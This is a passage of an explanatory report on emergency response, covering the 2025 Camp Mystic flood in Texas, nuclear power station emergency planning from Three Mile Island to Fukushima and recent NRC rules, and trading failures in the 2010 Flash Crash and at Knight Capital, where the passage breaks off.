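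Camp Mystic is often compared with two other places on the river. Mo-Ranch, a Presbyterian camp near Hunt, moved guests out of a building by the river early that night. Comfort, a town downstream, sounded its sirens. As far as is known, nobody staying at Mo-Ranch and no resident of Comfort died. Mo-Ranch is the fairer comparison because it had about as much time to act as Camp Mystic. Both camps had someone awake and watching the weather, but Mo-Ranch's staff moved people before they were sure it was necessary. Comfort is downstream of Hunt and Kerrville, so the flood took hours longer to get there. Its sirens are good evidence that a town can pass on a warning quickly, but they provide little evidence about whether sirens would have made people at Hunt leave in the middle of the night.

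### Why preparation goes unpaid

Kerr County officials knew about the flood danger before 2025. The county's emergency plan, signed in 2020, rated flash flooding "highly likely", with a "major" effect on public safety. The county had discussed flood sirens for years and had sought grants for them without success, but it didn't fund them.

Healy and Malhotra (2009) offer one explanation in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. The two political scientists compared county-level results of US presidential elections with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They also compared preparedness spending with later disaster losses, and estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of future damage. If both findings are right, politicians who want votes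 have a reason to neglect preparedness even though it is the better investment.

The estimate may be biased because governments don't hand out preparedness money at random, and places that apply for it may differ from others in ways that also reduce their losses. The 15 dollars is an average over many kinds of project, so a county can't use it to work out the value of a siren on a particular river. The study is also about presidential voting, and voters may judge county commissioners differently, for example if a siren raises their local taxes.

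The response to the flood only partly fits the theory. Texas began offering each eligible county at least 1 million dollars for sirens, and Kerr County was testing its first ones in May 2026. Legislators provided the money after a disaster, as the theory predicts, but they spent it on preparing for the next flood. Public attention to a disaster can evidently lead legislators to fund preparedness for a while.

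A lack of money explains much less of what happened at Camp Mystic. The camp already had loudspeakers, walkie-talkies, internet access, dozens of adults and a hill. It lacked an agreed signal for leaving, a named place to go and a rehearsal, which would have taken a few hours of staff time.

### Was the flood unprecedented?

Mikal Watts, a lawyer for the camp and its owners, told a court in March 2026 that nobody had seen a flood like this one before. According to Alabama Public Radio, he said that driving eight-year-olds out by bus would have drowned them all. In 1987, floodwater did overtake a bus evacuating another camp on the Guadalupe, and ten campers drowned. Moving several hundred children on foot, at night and in a thunderstorm, also carries risks.

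The flood's height at Hunt was less exceptional than the defence suggests. The river had reached 36.6 feet there in 1932, less than a foot below the 2025 peak. The 1932 flood washed away at least three cabins at Camp Mystic. The girls were at lunch when it came, and the director sent them out by the back door and up a hill. The 2025 flood came in the dark, which made it much harder to see and to escape. The gauge is at Hunt, and the camp lies upstream on the South Fork, so its readings don't show how the two floods compared at the cabins. Edward Eastland had never seen floodwater reach the cabins before 2025.

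Both sides can cite official flood maps. In 2011 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) placed most of the camp's riverside buildings in a flood hazard area. The camp challenged this with survey data, and in 2013 FEMA removed about fifteen structures from the area. The owners can argue that the government accepted their cabins as safe enough, while the families can reply that the challenge shows the owners knew about the hazard.

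The families' strongest argument is that the camp could have moved everyone uphill at every flash flood warning. Between October 2007 and July 2025, the Weather Service issued only two such warnings covering Camp Mystic during June, July or August, so campers would have had two bad nights in almost eighteen summers. Warnings had been far more frequent in the preceding years, with 34 in the camp seasons from 2002 to 2007, and long-serving staff may have learned to ignore them. By 2025, though, warnings were rare enough that the camp could easily have treated each one as real.

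Testifying in April 2026, night watchman Glenn Juenke recalled saying that a million different evacuation plans would have failed, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Camp Mystic hearing Day 3*. A lawyer for one of the families then asked whether every girl would have survived if someone had used the loudspeaker or a walkie-talkie to tell them to leave before 3:00. Juenke answered, "Yes, sir." The two statements can both be true, because there had been time to evacuate everybody earlier, but no plan could have saved them all by the time Juenke was pulling children through a window.

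### New laws and unfinished cases

In September 2025 Texas enacted two laws on youth camps and one on sirens. Camps must now submit their emergency plans to the state for approval every year, train all staff on them and brief campers at the start of each session. They also need a weather radio and a public-address system that works without the internet. The state may not license a camp with cabins in a floodplain, apart from narrow exceptions. A camp can no longer gain an exemption by successfully challenging a FEMA map. The siren law requires local governments to install and test sirens wherever the state identifies a need.

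New equipment alone would have changed little at Camp Mystic, which didn't use the loudspeakers it had. Requiring someone to read the plan before approving it is a more promising reform. According to KSAT's *State investigators issue final Camp Mystic report detailing cascading failures* (2026), lawmakers said the new laws fixed every deficiency in the report except the counsellors' inability to reach the owners, which they promised to address in the session beginning in January 2027. Representative Joe Moody thought the inquiry was incomplete. He noted in Texas Public Radio's *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures* (2026) that the committee hadn't yet examined trailer parks, rural homes or where the state had positioned its rescue resources. This is a large gap, because most of the people who died in the flood were not at Camp Mystic.

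Some camp operators sued over one of the costlier rules, which requires a fibre-optic connection and a second broadband link. The state then agreed not to enforce the fibre requirement in 2026 for camps that had another backup connection.

The lawsuits have moved slowly. Camp Mystic first tried to move five wrongful-death cases to private arbitration, according to Kailey Hunt (2026), in *Parents of girls who died at Camp Mystic want their day*. It filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2026, which paused the suits until a bankruptcy judge allowed them to resume in October. By then more than a dozen families were suing, according to Hunt (2026), in *Bankruptcy judge lifts pause on wrongful death lawsuits against Camp Mystic*. The parents of Mary Grace Baker, who was eight, filed another suit on the day the pause ended. Their lawyer says the camp had known of its flooding problem for decades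 and the disaster was "not an unforeseeable act of nature". CBS News' *Family of girl killed during Camp Mystic flooding sues, claiming negligence* also reports that two independent managers now make the camp's business and legal decisions because members of the Eastland family are defendants. The camp withdrew its application for a new licence to open in summer 2026 after the legislative hearing in April, according to CBS News' *Camp Mystic lacked emergency plans, delayed evacuation before deadly Texas floods*.

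A criminal investigation is also under way. The Texas Rangers, the state's investigative police, claim that adults at the camp were "aware of and consciously disregarded" a substantial risk of death (quoted in Gray, 2026, *Texas Rangers say Camp Mystic adults disregarded risk of death to campers*). The search warrants name manslaughter, criminally negligent homicide and child endangerment among the suspected offences (KSAT, 2026, *Texas Rangers seize iPhones, Apple watches in Camp Mystic criminal investigation*). A judge later refused the family's request to narrow the warrants (FOX 4, *Judge denies motion to limit the scope on Camp Mystic search warrants*).

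A conviction would require much more than proof of a bad plan. Jeremy Rosenthal, a lawyer not involved in the case, said in FOX 4's *Hearing to address search warrants in Camp Mystic fatal flood investigation* that prosecutors would need to show gross neglect, with ignored red flags. He expects the defence to call the flood an act of God, and the prosecution to answer that people in the Texas Hill Country should expect floods.

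## Emergency planning at nuclear power stations

The shift manager of an American nuclear power station has a chart that shows what a long list of instrument readings requires, and 15 minutes to apply it. Dick Eastland had to work out for himself what a flood warning required of Camp Mystic. US regulators built the nuclear system around accidents that could release radiation within about half an hour. No American station has yet had an accident that tested all of it. The most useful evidence comes from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which happened before most of the rules existed, and from the 2011 Fukushima evacuation, which was hurried and itself caused deaths.

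### The half-hour assumption

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. This heat is about 7 per cent of the reactor's full power at first, and still about 1 per cent several hours later. Without water to carry the heat away, the fuel melts and releases radioactive gas and particles. If these escape from the containment building around the reactor, the wind carries them over the neighbouring towns as a plume.

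The planning basis dates from before the Three Mile Island accident. *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (1978) presents the work of a task force led by Collins, Grimes and Galpin, with members from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, and the Environmental Protection Agency. The task force considered a range of accidents rather than planning for a single one, and assumed that a release could start between half an hour and a day after the first failure.

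It also proposed two planning zones. Until then, according to Senate testimony by Donna Hastie, the NRC had required planning outside the station only within about 3 miles. The first zone extends about 10 miles from the reactor and covers the danger from the passing plume, when people may have to take shelter or leave at once. The second extends about 50 miles and covers contaminated food, milk and water, which authorities have days or weeks to deal with. The 10-mile limit was a compromise: in most of the meltdowns the task force considered, doses beyond it would stay below the level at which authorities would order people to act, and in the worst ones, doses high enough to kill quickly would generally not extend past it.

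### Three hours at Three Mile Island

At about 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed the valve had shut. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident, but the operators reduced their flow because a misleading gauge made it seem that the system had too much water.

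Operators closed off the leak at 6:22 a.m., after more than two hours. Radiation alarms then went off around the plant. The station declared a site emergency just before 7:00 and a general emergency, its highest level, at 7:24. About half the core melted during the accident, but the containment held and very little radiation got out.

Almost all of those three hours were detection time. Once the radiation alarms sounded, the staff quickly declared an emergency and telephoned the state within minutes. If the containment had failed early, as in the fastest accidents the task force had considered, people nearby would have been breathing radioactive material for two hours or more before anyone told them.

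Two days later the opposite error occurred. NRC staff near Washington had just calculated that a release might produce 1,200 millirem per hour at ground level. When a helicopter measured that same level directly above a vent at the station, they took the reading as confirmation. Harold Collins, co-chairman of the 1978 task force, telephoned the state to recommend an evacuation out to 10 miles. The governor checked first and eventually advised only pregnant women and small children within 5 miles to leave, but well over 100,000 people left.

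The weakness of local plans was already known. When the NRC proposed new rules later that year, it noted that Congress's auditors had recommended licensing no new station without agreed plans for the surrounding area, in a report dated 30 March 1979, the third day of the accident. The NRC began a formal review of emergency planning in June, and in 1980 it adopted rules that introduced the planning zones and made the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for assessing state and local plans. According to the current regulation in eCFR, the official online edition of federal rules, the NRC still relies on FEMA's findings when it decides whether those plans are good enough for a licence.

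### Four classes and three clocks

American stations sort emergencies into four classes. A station moves from one class to the next when it reaches an emergency action level, a trigger that the company and the NRC have agreed beforehand. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* uses a loss of electricity at the Hatch station in Georgia to explain the sequence. Details vary between stations, but a typical sequence is as follows.

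| Class | Typical trigger in a power failure | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | No power from the grid for 15 minutes; the station's own generators are running | The company informs state and local authorities |
| Alert | Only one source of power left | Extra staff come in |
| Site Area Emergency | No alternating current from any source for 15 minutes | Authorities get ready to protect the public |
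| General Emergency | As above, and operators don't expect to restore power within about four hours | Authorities act at once |

A General Emergency can therefore begin while the fuel is still intact. Other triggers depend on the condition of the three barriers between the fuel and the public: the metal tubes around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment. If instruments show that two have failed and the third is in danger, the station declares a General Emergency without waiting for a radiation reading outside, because by the time monitors beyond the fence detect a plume, it is already moving towards people's homes.

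The response has three time limits. Regulations in NRC (2011) require the company to be able to classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the relevant reading becoming available in the control room, whether or not anyone there has understood it. Operators can apply a trigger without correctly diagnosing the accident, which addresses what went wrong at Three Mile Island. The company then has 15 minutes from the declaration to notify state and local authorities. The sirens and messages that alert the public must be able to reach essentially everyone in the 10-mile zone in about 15 minutes.

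Between the second clock and the third, state and local officials decide what to tell the public, according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* from NEI, the industry's trade association. The rules require them to be able to decide promptly but set no time limit. To save time, the company sends a recommendation with its notification of a General Emergency, often to evacuate everyone within 2 miles of the plant and within 5 miles downwind.

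### A fast accident against the clocks

Suppose a large pipe breaks, the emergency cooling fails, and the instrument readings immediately pass the trigger for a General Emergency. The release begins after half an hour, the shortest time in the 1978 planning basis, and the wind is blowing at 10 miles per hour. Everyone uses all the time allowed, and officials take 10 minutes to decide.

| Time after the break | Response | Plume |
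|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | Station declares a General Emergency | |
| 0:30 | State and county have the notification | Release begins |
| 0:40 | Officials decide what to tell the public | |
| 0:42 | | Reaches 2 miles |
| 0:55 | Public alert is complete | |
| 1:00 | | Reaches 5 miles |
| 1:30 | | Reaches 10 miles |

Even when everybody meets every deadline, a family 10 miles from the station has 35 minutes of warning and a family 5 miles away has 5 minutes. The plume reaches people 2 miles away 13 minutes before the alert is complete, so the area near the station is similar to the blind zone around an earthquake, where the shaking arrives before the warning.

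Both 15-minute periods are upper limits, though, and a practised crew should need much less time. If the declaration and the notification take 5 minutes each, the alert is complete at 0:35. The family at 2 miles then has 7 minutes, which is enough to go indoors, shut the windows and turn off the ventilation. Evacuating the whole 10-mile zone usually takes hours, so in the fastest accidents many evacuees would still be on the road under the plume. In a slow accident, such as a loss of power while the batteries still run the cooling, the same time limits leave people most of a day to act.

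Stations practise meeting these deadlines in a full exercise about every two years, in which NRC inspectors judge the company and FEMA judges the state and counties. Both agencies work from their joint *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019). Companies also report what share of their classifications, notifications and recommendations were correct and on time, and the NRC expects at least 90 per cent. Texas state inspectors, by contrast, checked only that Camp Mystic had a written plan.

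For a long time, players could predict how the exercises would go, because the accident got steadily worse and ended in a large radioactive release. In 2011 the NRC therefore required companies to vary the scenarios. Some exercises now jump almost straight to one of the two highest emergency classes, and others end with no release. The exercises still can't show whether an evacuation would work, because residents stay at home.

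### What the Fukushima evacuation cost

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the generators at the Fukushima Daiichi station at about 15:40. An hour later the operating company told the government it could not confirm that cooling water was reaching two of the reactors. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03 and at 21:23 ordered everyone within 3 km to leave. Like an American General Emergency, this order was based on the state of the plant, since monitors at the station's boundary didn't show a clear rise in radiation until early the next morning. On 12 March the government extended the evacuation first to 10 km and then, after an explosion, to 20 km, so that nearly 80,000 people had to leave.

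Most residents near the Fukushima Daiichi plant could drive away after the accident in March 2011, but hospital patients could not, and the hospitals had no workable plan for moving them all at once. Futaba Hospital was about 5 km from the reactors. On 14 March, buses took a large group of its bedridden patients and residents of a nearby care home to a school with no medical equipment. The buses made a detour of more than 200 km that lasted about ten hours, and several people died on the way. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that at least 60 patients from hospitals and care homes within 20 km of the plant had died by the end of March. The causes included cold, dehydration and interrupted treatment.

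A much larger number comes from local panels, which certify "disaster-related deaths" so that families can receive condolence payments. The disaster caused these deaths indirectly, for instance through exhaustion, lost medical care or suicide. Fukushima Prefecture's total is above 2,300, more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. Neighbouring Miyagi has fewer than 1,000, although the tsunami killed several times as many people there. The difference suggests that the nuclear evacuation caused a large part of Fukushima's total. But the total also includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami, and people who died after months or years in temporary housing. It reflects the harm of long displacement at least as much as the harm of a quick decision to evacuate, and a government can order people out quickly and still let them return sooner than Japan did.

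More patients might have survived if they had stayed. The epidemiologist Shuhei Nomura and colleagues compared residents who moved with those who stayed at seven care homes 20 to 40 km from the station. After adjustment for differences such as age and health, the evacuees died at about 1.8 times the rate of those who stayed. The first, hurried move was the most dangerous, at about 3.4 times the rate. The homes didn't choose evacuees at random, so other differences may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is large, and the United Nations committee that assesses radiation has found no harm to the health of Fukushima's residents that it can attribute to radiation exposure.

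Defenders of the evacuation point out that doses were low partly because people had left and partly because the wind blew much of the release out to sea. Officials couldn't have known either of those things on 12 March. Sheltering also needs supplies, and a hospital can't shelter patients if its staff have fled and its heating has failed. From 15 March the government told people between 20 and 30 km from the plant to stay indoors, and lorry drivers stopped delivering food, fuel and medicine to the area.

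The evidence best supports treating healthy people and frail patients differently. Healthy people can leave early at fairly low risk. Frail patients should usually stay in a solid building until there are suitable vehicles, nurses to travel with them and beds at the destination, unless the expected dose is very high. Staff and several days' supplies for the building therefore need to be arranged in advance. In an earlier comparison of five care homes, Nomura's group found that deaths did not rise after the evacuation at one home but almost tripled at another, so how each home carried out the move probably mattered a great deal.

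Decisions based on the state of the plant can be wrong because people far away may misjudge that state. On 16 March the NRC advised Americans within 50 miles of Fukushima to leave, partly because it mistakenly believed that a pool of used fuel had run dry.

### Smaller zones for newer reactors

The NRC now cites the harm evacuations cause as a reason to plan fewer of them. Its *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative set of rules for small reactors and for designs that don't use ordinary water as coolant. Accidents in these reactors tend to develop more slowly and release less radioactive material. Developers may calculate their own emergency planning zone instead of using the standard 10 miles. The calculation is based on where someone could receive more than 1 rem in the four days after a release (roughly three years' worth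 of natural background radiation in the United States) and where people would need to act promptly on a prepared plan. If that area lies inside the station's fence, the reactor needs no zone outside it.

NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would extend this approach to every reactor. Emergency planning zones would generally have a radius of 2 to 10 miles, but the zone for a reactor producing less than 300 megawatts of heat could end at the site boundary. The rule would remove the 50-mile food zone, though plans would still have to cover contaminated food and water. Applicants would describe how they had consulted state and local governments instead of submitting those governments' plans.

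The NRC argues that decades of research have shown the 1978 analysis to be too pessimistic about the size and timing of releases. It wants to keep automatic, immediate evacuation for the most severe accidents and let officials decide what to do in others based on the evidence. When the NRC announced the proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026).

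Reducing a zone's radius from 10 miles to 2 would cut its area by 96 per cent. NRC answers that the zone only marks where a prepared, immediate response is necessary, and that authorities can extend the response during an accident if needed. Fukushima weakens that argument. Before 2011, Japan had planned for 8 to 10 km, and when the evacuation order was extended to 20 km, towns and hospitals had to improvise. NRC's comparison with international standards is also incomplete. It cites the inner zone of 3 to 5 km that the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends around large reactors, but the agency's guidance adds an outer zone of 15 to 30 km where authorities also prepare for urgent action. The case for smaller zones is much stronger for a small reactor that can't release much radioactive material than for the large ones already running.

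The proposal is not yet law. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gave the NRC 18 months to finish revising its rules, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The NRC therefore has until 23 November 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that Nieh expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The NRC has finished a different rule, on reusing government test data, which it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

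### What the system takes for granted

Much of this planning works because engineers understand how a reactor fails. They can calculate how fast fuel heats up when it loses cooling, and they know the temperatures at which its metal tubes fail. The stages follow a fairly reliable order: cooling is lost, the fuel is damaged, and then radioactive material is released. Operators can therefore treat a low water level as a warning, and planners can sort emergencies into four classes of increasing severity. Without that physical sequence, planners would have trouble choosing readings that justify action before harm is visible.

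Emergency planning zones depend on the station having a fixed location. The radiation dose generally falls with distance, the plume follows the wind, and planners know which schools, hospitals and roads lie within 10 miles. They can put up sirens, estimate how long an evacuation would take and rehearse with the same county officials year after year. AI plans that borrow from nuclear safety can't use zones like these for software that runs in many places at once.

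Any organisation can adopt other parts of nuclear emergency planning. It can measure the time allowed for declaring an emergency from when a reading becomes available, name one person on each shift who must make the declaration, and notify outsiders before it has an explanation. It can also estimate how many deaths the response is likely to cause before choosing what triggers it.

These assumptions sometimes fail even at a reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that minimum staffing was based on the assumption that only one reactor at a site would be in trouble at a time. Hatch, which has two reactors, planned for 26 people on shift and 17 more within an hour. At Fukushima, three reactors melted down. The flood also cut power to the instruments, and for hours operators had no reliable reading of the water level in the cores. At American stations, the shift manager also declares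 an emergency if the control room loses its important readings for 15 minutes.

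## Two trading failures: the Flash Crash of 2010 and Knight Capital in 2012

A faulty trading program can lose more than a hundred million dollars in 15 minutes, the time a nuclear station's crew has to declare an emergency. Exchanges and some brokers therefore automate the first response, usually a short halt. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, and a five-second halt in the futures market came just before the recovery. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market over about 45 minutes. Knight had no automatic stop on the program responsible, and its staff left the program running while they looked for the fault.

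### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Staff of both agencies reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The crash began with the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

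At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. It used an automated program that was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon sold them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had taken more than five hours to complete a sale of that size earlier that year.

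The high trading volume made it hard to see that there were too few buyers. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, reports how many E-Minis people had standing orders to buy.

| Time | Standing orders to buy (contracts) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | About 100,000 | |
| Mid-afternoon | Under 50,000 | The automated sale begins at 2:32 |
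| 2:40 | 15,000 | The price starts to fall, losing 5 per cent in five minutes |
| About 2:45 | About 1,000 | Trading stops for five seconds at 2:45:28 |
| 2:45 to 2:55 | | The price recovers; the automated sale ends at 2:51 |

Traders could not see most of this. Orders close to the current price stayed plentiful for most of the afternoon, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as the price fell. The orders that vanished were further from the current price, and only someone with the full order book could have noticed.

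Software at CME, the exchange where the E-Mini trades, triggered the five-second stop automatically. It pauses trading when it detects that existing orders could push the price too far in one jump. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared, and the price stabilised soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is too short for a person to assess a market but ample for computers to place new orders. CME Group (2010) afterwards urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets. One recovery doesn't prove that the pause caused it, since a 5 per cent discount might have brought buyers back anyway, but the timing is consistent with that explanation, and a five-second delay causes little disruption.

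The share markets had no common pause of this kind, and the worst prices occurred there, after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell told SEC staff that they had cut back or stopped because prices were moving so fast that they suspected their data, or because they had reached their own risk limits. Each firm protected itself sensibly, but because they stopped at different times and in different ways, sellers found hardly any buyers. Shares in Procter & Gamble, a household-goods company, were down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later, then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

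Some shares and funds changed hands for a cent. Trading firms had left placeholder orders at prices they never expected anyone to accept, and these were the only buy orders left. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2:40, so a sale at half the earlier price was not cancelled.

### The dispute over the cause

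*The Flash Crash*, a presentation of research on the E-Mini, quotes a survey in which over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main cause of the day's volatility. The research found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. Berman similarly concluded that high-frequency firms in the share markets had not started the wave of selling, but that they "did ride that wave down". Seventeen of these firms accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the money traded, about their usual share, and took as many standing orders as they supplied.

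Critics also doubted that the mutual fund company's sale was to blame, because its program sold half the contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising. Berman replied that the sale changed how other traders behaved, and that this took some minutes to spread. His explanation is plausible, but it is harder to test than a simple match between sales and price falls. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In 2015 the American authorities accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year.

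An automatic pause responds to the price whatever the cause, so it doesn't depend on knowing why the price moved. Investigators needed about three months just to assemble the share-trading records into one database, which they then analysed mostly minute by minute.

### Market-wide halts and price bands

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC approved a trial of the first new safeguard, which paused trading in a large company's shares everywhere if the price moved by 10 per cent or more within five minutes. About a dozen companies' shares triggered the pause in the first few months.

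The SEC approved the lasting arrangements on 31 May 2012 and describes them in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. One is a system of price bands called "limit up-limit down". Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain how it works in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. Each share has a reference price, usually its average over the last five minutes. For large companies, the band extends 5 per cent either side of the reference price, and is twice as wide just after the market opens and just before it closes. Smaller companies have wider bands.

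If a share's reference price is 100 dollars, nobody may trade it below 95 dollars. If the lowest asking price falls to 95 dollars and stays there for more than 15 seconds, trading in the share stops on every exchange for at least five minutes. If buyers return within the 15 seconds, trading continues. The band therefore prevents trades at one cent without stopping trading for every brief dip.

Price bands limit how fast a share can fall, but not how far. If a share loses 1 per cent a minute, its five-minute average lags the price by only about two and a half minutes, so the price stays inside the band. At that rate, the share could lose a third of its value in 40 minutes without triggering a pause.

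The other safeguard, the market-wide halt, limits the size of a fall. The exchanges introduced such halts after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger them. The revised rules stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

### August 2015 and March 2020

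The price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the E-Mini fell to its 5 per cent limit before the share markets opened. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached its low, 7.8 per cent below Friday's close, by 9:35 a.m., and five minutes later it was above its opening price.

The bands produced 1,278 halts in that short time and the hours that followed, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most such products are funds whose shares trade on an exchange, and a fund's price should stay close to the value of its holdings. When the fund is cheaper than its holdings, traders close the gap by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds, but they can't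 do this safely if either is halted or hasn't opened.

Many of the halts were unhelpful. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, points out that 60 per cent of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Those halts interrupted the recovery, and investors who had to sell just before them got a poor price. But the halts don't explain the original fall. Gerig and Murphy found that funds were much more likely to pause if their trading volume had jumped or their number of standing orders had dropped sharply. The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved least with it, probably because investors sell such funds when they want to get out of the whole market quickly.

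The market-wide halt arguably should have triggered that morning but didn't. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC's summary, attributes this to the official S&P 500 index using each company's price on its home exchange. By 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened only 38 per cent of its companies in the index, and the calculation still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. The index showed a fall of 5.2 per cent, but at current prices it would have shown about 8 per cent, enough to pass the 7 per cent trigger. The error probably did little harm, since a 15-minute halt would have stopped trading just as prices recovered.

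Exchanges then changed how the system sets its price bands. Some shares had opened without a trade, so the band formed around a price nobody had paid. Since July 2016 the system has used a different reference price in those cases, and NYSE reports that unnecessary pauses fell by about 75 per cent. The exchanges also changed how a share reopens after a pause. In a January 2017 notice, the SEC quoted a commenter who expected this change to make a second halt soon afterwards less likely.

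The market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) studied these halts at the SEC's request. According to a summary by the exchange operator MIAX (2022), the group concluded that the halts had worked as intended, appeared to have calmed the market and had done no harm. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made the circuit breakers permanent.

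The group consisted of exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and industry advisers, so it was judging rules that its own members ran. It also couldn't compare March 2020 with the same month without halts. On 16 March trading stopped soon after the opening, and the S&P 500 still closed about 12 per cent down. That doesn't count against the halts, because the pandemic was a real reason for shares to be worth less, and a halt is meant to prevent disorderly trading, not to hold prices up. But "calming" therefore refers to how people traded rather than how much they lost.

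### Does a visible limit speed up selling?

Traders know which price limits trigger a halt. As the price approaches one, anyone who wants to sell has a reason to do so before trading stops, and this selling may push the price to the limit sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Critical Market Crashes* reports the argument that a halt can add to risk in this way, and notes that France, Switzerland and Israel, which had strict halts in 1987, also had some of that year's largest losses. This is weak evidence, because the three countries differed from the rest in many other ways.

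In January 2016, new rules in China stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first day the rules applied, and again on 7 January. On 7 January, trading resumed for only a minute or two after the pause before the index reached the 7 per cent limit, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The authorities suspended the rules that evening.

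The narrow gap between the limits was probably the worst feature. After the first halt, prices could fall only two more percentage points before sellers were locked in until the next day. The American rules leave six points between the first and second halts, and neither halt ends trading for the day. But investors were also worried about China's currency and about an expected wave of sales by large shareholders. Those worries would have lowered prices under any rules, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the fall the limits caused.

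*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus on the magnet effect. A study of the Korean stock market observed it, while one of American Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to turn back. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) favours the opposite of the magnet effect. However, it concerns daily limits on single Chinese shares, which still allow trading at the limit price, so sellers have less reason to hurry than they do before a complete halt.

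The closest evidence on complete halts is a study of March 2020 by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade association. It found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, and that prices were more stable and more informative afterwards. The association's members operate halts, so independent confirmation would be welcome. Still, the study's findings come from actual trades and are hard to reconcile with a strong magnet effect in the United States. The case against badly spaced limits is stronger than the case against halts in general.

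### Knight Capital's old program

All these safeguards respond to market prices. They don't identify which firm has a fault, and a firm can ruin itself without moving prices enough to trigger them. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) documents its failure unusually well. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

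Knight used a program called SMARS to split large orders into small ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the large order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

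In July 2012 Knight wrote software for a NYSE programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The software was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the new software to the eight SMARS servers missed one. On that server, an order carrying the marker would start Power Peg, which no longer had a way to stop.

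Knight had a warning on the morning of the failure. From 8:01 a.m., orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before it did any harm.

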